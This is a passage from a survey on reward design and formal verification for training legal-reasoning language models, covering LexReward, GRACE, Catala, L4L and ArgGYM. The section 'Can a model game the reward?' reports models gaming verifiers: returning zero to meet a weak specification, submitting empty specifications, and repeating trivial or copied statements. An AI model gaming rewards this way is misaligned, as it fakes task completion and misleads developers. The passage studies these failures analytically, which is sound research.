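*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating the reward from the recorded answer. It divides the quality of a legal answer into three dimensions: Style (vocabulary and sentence structure), Element (the parties, facts, statutes and decision), and Chain (whether the reasoning is in order, complete, correct and free of repetition). An LLM judge scores Element and some of Chain without seeing a reference answer. Because these scores often tie, the researchers used them to build pairs of better and worse answers, then trained reward models on the pairs.

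They then trained a separate model on each dimension. The middle row of the table shows the usual alternative, which rewards the model for matching the recorded result or, for Style, the reference text.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element (%) | Chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked answers | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Adding a reward for matching the reference | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
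| Adding the *LexReward* reward model | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The gain in Element is substantial, while the gains in Style and Chain are small. Element tests, among other things, how well the model predicts charges, statutes and sentences. The model therefore matched the recorded answers better with a reward that did not use them than with one that did.

This reward gives a minority answer a better chance of scoring well than the others described so far, because the score does not depend on any court's result. But the grader still has to decide whether the conclusion and reasoning are correct, and it may mark down an answer that differs from its own. The published tests cannot show whether this happens, because they compare the trained models' work with recorded answers and judgments.

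The Style score measures how closely an answer resembles real Chinese judgments in its legal terms, emotive words, conjunctions, sentence lengths and common phrases. Like the reward in *Better Call Reward*, it measures only surface features, but it penalises too much jargon as well as too little, so a model cannot raise it indefinitely by adding more. Its bias is instead towards writing like a judge, which is the wrong style for a good letter of advice or a forceful speech for the defence.

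### Credit that depends on an earlier step

Most rubrics add up points as though the criteria were independent. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, observe that this can reward a later step whose foundation is missing. A response might apply the emergency exception neatly to the scooter rider after getting the exception itself wrong. Their method links such criteria and reduces the credit for the later one:

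$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_j\big)$$

Here p_i is the grader's score for criterion i, q_j is the adjusted score of a prerequisite j, and λ_j is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. λ_j is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition without which the criterion does not apply. Suppose the grader gives 0.1 for stating the exception correctly and 0.9 for applying it. If the statement is a strong prerequisite, the adjusted score for applying the exception is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

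On PLawBench, the benchmark of practical legal tasks, a model trained with this reward scored 75.2, compared with 68.4 for simple addition and 65.0 for cancelling all credit whenever a prerequisite failed. Another model showed the same pattern. Lv and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule removes deserved credit when the grader misjudges a prerequisite.

If the rubric rewards reaching a court's result, the method does too, even though it does not use that result directly. It also cannot represent some structures that defeasible arguments need, because Lv and colleagues exclude relations in which criteria are alternatives, rule each other out, or are non-monotonic. A developer therefore cannot specify that a narrow reading of "vehicle" and the emergency exception are two routes to "not liable", or that meeting one criterion defeats another.

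The exam candidate who argues that the scooter is not a vehicle would therefore still get at most 40 per cent. The developer could instead give 4 points for deciding whether the scooter is a vehicle and deduct 6 from any answer that says it is but ignores the exception. Answers reaching either conclusion could then get full marks, though a good discussion of the exception would earn nothing extra.

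### Assigned sides and missing facts

Changing the task may work better than adjusting the score. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,915 questions built from Canadian federal legislation. In 914 of them, the model has to argue for an assigned party and answer the strongest counterargument. In 334, the scenario leaves out a fact needed to decide the case, and the question doesn't hint that anything is missing. The other 667 have complete facts and a single answer.

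In one example, a foreign state has bought a house in Ottawa for its diplomats, although the law forbids non-Canadians from buying homes. The model represents the state and can rely on a clause that protects purchases for diplomatic purposes. Some questions assign the weaker side, so the model has to build the best case available. The reference answers separate the one-sided argument from a neutral assessment of both readings of the law, which shows a model trained on them that arguing for a client is different from believing the client is right.

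Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate reference answers written by another model, rather than using reinforcement learning. When given the statute, the trained model cited 78 per cent of the sections that the reference answers relied on, up from 58 per cent. The researchers did not measure whether it argued more persuasively or noticed missing facts more often, and no legal expert has checked the whole collection. GRACE is therefore better evidence that developers can produce such tasks cheaply than that models learn advocacy from them.

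The tasks could still be used as rewards. Missing facts suit an outcome reward well, because a developer who removes a fact knows what the model should notice. The developer should also include the complete version of each case, so that a program that treats every case as complete is right only half the time. In GRACE, such a program would be right for 667 of the 1,001 scenarios without an assigned side, or two-thirds. But a model that learns to spot a missing fact has not necessarily learned to recognise a disputed point of law, as in the scooter case, where lawyers disagree even though every fact is known.

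When a question assigns a side, the reward can be based on comparing arguments for the same client, without knowing how a court ruled. If the task is to argue both sides in one answer, adding the scores would let a strong case for one side make up for a weak case for the other. An answer that scored 0.9 and 0.2 would beat one that scored 0.5 on both sides. Using the lower of the two scores, as Shi and colleagues do for reasoning steps, would favour the balanced answer.

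That rule would be wrong for easy cases. A pilot who lands for fun in one of Rother's parks without consent has no good defence, and requiring a model to score highly for both sides would encourage it to invent one. Some training questions should therefore have only one defensible answer, and the model should earn full marks for saying so.

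## Which parts of a legal argument can a machine verify?

Someone who grades a whole legal answer has to judge many things at once. Some of them need no judgment, and an ordinary computer program can check those without a rubric or an LLM judge. Suppose an answer about the ambulance in the park cites the by-law, quotes its ban on vehicles, works out the fine for breaking it, considers the emergency exception and concludes that the driver is not liable. A program could check something about each of these parts:

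| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source exists | The by-law is real | Whether it is still in force and supports the point |
| The quotation is accurate | The by-law contains those words | Whether other words in it matter more |
| The calculation is right | The fine follows from the figures entered | Whether they are the right figures |
| A required step is present | The answer discusses the exception | Whether it discusses the exception well |
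| The conclusion follows from the stated premises | Anyone who accepts the premises should accept the conclusion | Whether the premises are true |

None of these checks shows that a contested premise is right. In the scooter case, the officer assumes that "vehicle" covers every scooter, and the rider assumes that it covers only dangerous machines. Each conclusion follows from its premise, so both answers can pass every check. That is fair because both are defensible, but an answer based on the premise that scooters are animals can also pass the last check.

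Developers already use some of these checks as rewards. Hu and colleagues, for example, reward citations to statutes that exist, but four of their six auxiliary rewards concern only layout, citation format and style.

Checking whether a conclusion follows is the most ambitious of the five checks, and ordinary legal inferences often fail it. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 400 examples from a collection of real confidentiality agreements. The original labels recorded whether a clause supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. The paper applied a stricter test, under which a clause supports a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the clause is. This moved 89 examples from "supports" or "contradicts" to "neither".

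In one of them, an agreement covered all information regardless of how someone disclosed it. Most readers would infer that it covered spoken information, but a strict logician needs another premise, that speaking is a way of disclosing information. A lawyer who draws this inference reasons soundly but leaves a premise unstated, as lawyers do whenever they assume that no exception applies. Two annotators disagreed about 19 per cent of the labels, mostly over whether a clause gave enough support without such a premise.

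The study also found that all five language models sometimes gave answers that contradicted the logic program's result, despite instructions to run the program. A developer who wants a formal check therefore has to run it separately. Doing so does not guarantee better answers, because a model still has to translate the contract into logic. Claude Sonnet 4.6's own answers matched the strict labels 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for the program's answers based on the same model's translations.

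### How Catala handles exceptions

Statutes usually state a general rule and then its exceptions. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, describe a programming language with the same structure. They designed it for what they call computational law, such as taxes and family benefits, where officials mostly calculate and seldom have to interpret. A Catala definition has the form

$$\langle e_1, \dots, e_n \mid j :\!- c \rangle$$

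where j is the condition of the base rule, c is its result and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. The program works out the value as follows:

- If exactly one exception applies, the program uses that exception's value.
- If two or more exceptions apply, it stops and reports a conflict.
- If no exception applies and j is true, it uses c.
- If no exception applies and j is false, there is no value.

Under section 121 of the US tax code, people who sell their main home pay no tax on the first $250,000 of their gain. Married couples who file a joint return and meet certain conditions pay none on the first $500,000. Suppose the gain is $400,000. No exception applies to a single owner, so the base rule sets the limit and she owes tax on $150,000. For a qualifying couple, the exception replaces that limit and they owe nothing. If a programmer encoding these rules forgot to mark the couple's limit as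 an exception, both limits would apply to the couple and the program would stop instead of choosing one.

A conflict report does not always mean that the law conflicts. Rother's by-law lets a pilot land in an emergency or with the council's consent. If a programmer wrote these as two exceptions, a pilot who had both an emergency and consent would cause a conflict under the 2021 definition, even though both exceptions lead to the same result. The programmer should write one exception that covers either situation.

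Programming a statute also exposes questions that its wording leaves open. Section 121 requires the seller to have owned and lived in the home for two of the last five years. To program this rule, Merigoux and colleagues had to establish that two years means 730 days and that the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap. When they programmed the rules for French family benefits, they found an error in the official software.

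### A one-month deadline in Germany

Heydari and Leowald use German deadlines as an example of law that a program can apply. Suppose someone receives a letter on 31 January 2027 and has one month to reply. The German civil code gives the deadline in four steps:

1. The day of receipt does not count, so the month begins on 1 February.
2. A one-month period normally ends on the day of the next month with the same number as the day of receipt, which would be 31 February.
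3. As that date does not exist, the period ends on the last day of the month, 28 February.
4. That day is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday 1 March.

The German code has a rule for when a month is too short to include the calculated day, but other laws may not, and a programmer who rounds up instead of down will get a different date. In *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) added a way for Catala programmers to specify the rounding rule where the law provides one. Another program can then look for calculations where the choice of rounding could change the result.

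No calculation can establish when the letter arrived. The recipient may say 31 January, and the sender several days earlier. But the program can show when this dispute matters. Receipt on any day from 27 January to 1 February gives the same deadline, Monday 1 March, because February is short and the 27th and 28th fall on a weekend. Receipt on 26 January gives Friday 26 February. A reply on 1 March is therefore late only if the letter arrived on or before 26 January, so a court needs to decide only whether it did.

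Receipt can raise a legal question as well as a factual one. Because 31 January 2027 is also a Sunday, lawyers might disagree about whether a letter pushed through an office door that day is received then or when the office opens on Monday. Both dates lead to 1 March, so the answer makes no difference here.

### A proposal to train on formal checks

Heydari and Leowald want to build a legal AI system around such checks. A language model would translate statutes and precedents into a formal language that extends Catala with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and dates. A small separate program, called the kernel, would check the translation and calculate the result. The model would then explain the verified result in ordinary language.

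The kernel would include an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. To prove that a tax is never negative, the kernel uses the solver to search for a case in which it is. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the tax is not negative for any taxpayer. If it finds one, the developer has an example of the error. Lim and colleagues use solvers similarly, for instance to check whether their traffic rules could give one car two speed limits on the same road and day.

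The kernel's verdicts would also serve as rewards for training the model with GRPO. A translation would receive full reward if it was well formed and passed test cases taken from legal commentary and worked examples, partial reward if it was well formed but failed the tests, and none if it was badly formed. This training would therefore mainly teach the model to translate law into code.

For calculations such as deadlines, Heydari and Leowald promise a result that provably follows from the formal rules. For questions that need judgment, they promise only that the argument has the right structure. Their example is the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which lets Congress regulate the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move in it, and activities that substantially affect it. For activities in this last category, they list five factors:

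- whether the activity is economic
- whether the statute requires a link to interstate movement
- whether Congress made findings about the effect on commerce
- whether the causal connection is too weak
- whether the states have traditionally regulated the area

For each factor, the model enters "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and gives a written reason. The kernel checks that all five entries are present, consistent and in the right order.

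One answer could say that growing marijuana at home for one's own medical use is economic because it affects the national market, and another could say that it isn't because nobody sells anything. Both would pass, because the kernel doesn't assess the reasons. An answer that entered "neutral" for all five factors, with meaningless reasons, would also count as addressing them. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court treated such growing as economic, and a developer could add that ruling to the formal rules. The kernel would then check whether an answer followed the ruling, but not whether its argument was good.

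Even the structural rules can be disputed. If the model's analysis counts a link to interstate movement in Congress's favour, the kernel rejects it, because the case should have been decided under the earlier category of people and things in commerce. The factor could therefore never favour Congress in the test that lists it. A lawyer might well object to this rule, but the kernel would enforce it on every answer.

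### Can a model game the reward?

Heydari and Leowald argue that the reward is "non-gameable in the relevant sense" because a sound checker never rewards an output it cannot certify. That is true relative to the formal rules, but those rules may differ from the law, which is what a developer wants the model to get right. Heydari and Leowald call this difference the specification gap and accept that their system would not remove it. A model in training can learn to exploit this gap.

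In an example from outside law, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a verifier that proves whether a program meets a written specification. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. One of these tasks concerned packing cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only a non-negative answer, so the model returned zero. Another specification already contained a function that calculated the area of a farm, and the model called it. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier was right to accept them.

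Tan examined the outputs for only five tasks, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. When he repeated the training on tasks with better specifications, the reward peaked at 24.7 per cent, but those tasks were also harder. The experiment does show that a perfect verifier can reward useless work.

Tan's model could not change the specification, whereas Heydari and Leowald's model would write the formal rules itself, which gives it more ways to earn reward without doing the task. *SpecRL* (2026) describes training a model to write specifications. An empty specification that is true of every program can pass verification and outscore a meaningful attempt that fails, so the developers gave empty specifications no reward. In *FormaRL* (2025), a model learned to translate mathematics into a formal language. When the reward checked only syntax, the model wrote the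 same simple statement for every problem, and when the reward checked only whether the meaning matched, it copied the problem in ordinary language.

Partial credit for well-formed code creates a similar incentive. If only one of eight translations of a by-law is well formed, GRPO reinforces that translation as strongly as it would a perfect one, even if the code has nothing to do with the by-law.

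Heydari and Leowald plan further checks that would catch some of these failures. They would test the code on worked examples, compare its structure with the statute's, and translate it back into ordinary language to see whether it still means the same thing. With enough good tests, irrelevant code would seldom earn full marks. But their argument that the reward cannot be gamed would then depend on the quality of the tests as well as the soundness of the solver.

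### When the formal rules misstate the law

Sometimes the specification gap is easy to close. Heydari and Leowald summarise the German code as ending a period on the day that corresponds to the day before the trigger. Read literally, this is wrong for a period that starts when a letter arrives. A program based on it would give someone who received a letter on 15 March 2027 until 14 April to reply, when the correct date is 15 April. Heydari and Leowald want the kernel to prove that the deadline never falls before the trigger and that adjusting for weekends never makes it earlier. The faulty program would satisfy both conditions, but one worked example from a textbook would reveal the mistake, because lawyers agree on the right date.

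Finding the right formal rule is harder when experts disagree. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently turned the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into formal rules. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3 per cent matched in meaning.

Language models also produce conflicting versions of the same law. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine model-written versions of ten EU provisions, using a solver to find cases where the versions would lead to different decisions. Some of these cases matched real controversies among legal commentators, so the method could help lawyers find the points that need their judgment. But structural similarity between two versions did not predict how far their decisions would differ, which counts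 against the plan to reward code for mirroring a statute's structure.

Another test does not require a correct version for comparison. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had a model translate rules from two Texas codes into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Rules that failed had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in meaning as rules that passed. The test finds unstable translations, but a rule will still pass if the model misreads "vehicle" the same way both times.

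A machine can test a reading of a law against independent records of what people did. South Korea changed its definition of small and medium-sized firms in 2015 but let firms that qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. Lawyers can read the law as giving such firms a further three years' grace or as denying it, and a programmer could implement either reading without error. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, compared both readings with the status that firms disclosed in their annual reports. The readings gave different answers for 189 reports, of which 130 matched the reading that denies the further grace period and 59 matched the reading that grants it.

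These figures show which reading firms mostly followed, not whether it was legally correct. Bae found no court decision or official guidance on the point. He warns more generally that a program can score well merely because its author and its grader read the law the same way.

The gap is smallest where officials have already done most of the interpreting. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into code. They checked every box against worked tax returns and had the model rewrite the code for any box that was wrong. The finished code got every box right on 51 new returns prepared by accountants, while the best model working without such code got 66 per cent of returns right. Han and colleagues chose forms because the instructions need far less interpretation than the statutes behind them. They note that agreement on a limited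 set of returns can't prove the code right for every taxpayer.

### L4L, a system for Chinese criminal cases

Heydari and Leowald report no implemented system. They base their argument on the success of similar methods in mathematics and on a few small legal studies. The nearest working example is L4L, which Chen, Cai and colleagues built and tested on Chinese criminal cases (*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, 2025).

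L4L first has a language model translate the criminal code and its official interpretations into formal conditions. For each case, one model extracts the facts and likely statutes from the prosecution's point of view, and another does the same for the defence. A solver checks which statutes and sentencing ranges fit those facts. Another model then writes the verdict and chooses a sentence, guided by similar past cases.

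The table compares L4L with the language model it uses. F1 combines the share of predicted statutes that were correct with the share of correct statutes that the system found.

| System | Specific offences (F1, %) | General provisions (F1, %) | Average sentencing error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 75.5 | 31.1 | 8.8 |
| L4L | 79.0 | 39.1 | 8.3 |
| L4L without formal reasoning | 61.0 | 25.3 | 20.9 |

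Without its solver, L4L does much worse than GPT-5.2 alone, so the solver must partly be correcting errors that the rest of L4L introduces. With the solver, L4L does modestly better than GPT-5.2. When Chen and colleagues altered facts so that different statutes applied, L4L identified 62.6 per cent of these statutes and GPT-5.2 identified 59.6 per cent.

The solver can miss errors in the facts it is given, as the paper's worked example shows. In the case summary, a man sold 10 grams of the drug MDMA, but the facts extracted for both sides give the amount as 6 grams. The solver correctly found that 6 grams was below the 20-gram threshold for a heavier sentence. The error did not affect the result, because 10 grams is also below the threshold, but the solver would have reached the same result from the 6-gram figure even if the man had sold 60 grams. One side also described him as an organiser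 and the other as an intermediary, and checking each description against the statute could not show which was true.

Court rulings also influence L4L's formal rules. Chen and colleagues tested the rules on past cases and revised them when the results differed greatly from the courts' decisions. This can fix bad translations, but it may also build the courts' habits into rules that look like a neutral statement of the statute. L4L doesn't cover case law or open-textured rules. It uses the solver to check answers, not to train the model, so it doesn't test Heydari and Leowald's claims about training.

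### Training on defeasible arguments

Deveci and colleagues avoid the specification gap by giving the model a complete formal theory and asking only about that theory. Their benchmark and training environment, ArgGYM, has twelve kinds of task in ASPIC+, a formal framework that builds arguments from strict and defeasible rules. Six mainly require the model to analyse a theory, for example by working out which claims survive or which would change after an update. The other six require it to change the theory, for example to defeat an accepted claim or rescue a defeated one.

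An analysis task based on the ambulance case might list all the arguments and ask whether the driver is liable. A construction task might ask for an addition that defeats the emergency argument. Telephone records showing that nobody was ill would defeat it, as would proof that the driver had caused the accident, if that removes the excuse. The program adds the model's proposal to the theory and recalculates which arguments prevail. It can therefore accept different solutions without a list of them, unlike a program that looks for one recorded answer.

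Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, with GRPO. It earned a full reward for a complete solution, and four of the analysis tasks also gave partial credit. They then tested it on 1,440 problems that they had not used in training:

| Problems solved completely (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20.4 | 53.3 |
| Constructing a change | 24.4 | 80.0 |
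| Analysing a theory | 16.4 | 26.6 |
| Levels beyond those in training | 6.2 | 38.4 |

Most of the improvement came from construction. The gain at new levels suggests that the model learned more than the particular patterns it had practised. But it never learned to choose priorities between premises under the weakest-link principle. Only one of 2,480 attempts at this task earned a reward during training, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. None of the other models that Deveci and colleagues tested solved more than 26.7 per cent of such problems. On a similar set of problems covering all twelve tasks, only two models without this training did better than the trained one. The better of the two, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4 per cent.

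The skill transferred to only some questions in ordinary language. The model gained 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points on two benchmarks that state their rules and exceptions explicitly. On 440 yes-or-no questions about non-monotonic reasoning from another benchmark, it lost 2.0 points overall, with larger losses of 6.7 points on one type of question about exceptions and 6.3 on questions about priority. Its score did not change on Belief-R, which tests whether a model withdraws a conclusion when new evidence calls for it, and it almost never withdrew the conclusion before or after training. These results come from one training run of one small model, so they are an example of what such training can do and may not be typical.

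They still show that defeasibility alone does not prevent automatic scoring. A conclusion can have a definite status now even if a new fact may later overturn it, and a program can calculate that status and reward a model for finding it. Contested premises are a separate problem, which ArgGYM avoids by supplying every premise and priority, or a way to test any that the model adds. If the police officer and the scooter rider each wrote down a theory of their case, the same program would correctly calculate "liable" from the officer's theory and "not liable" from the rider's.
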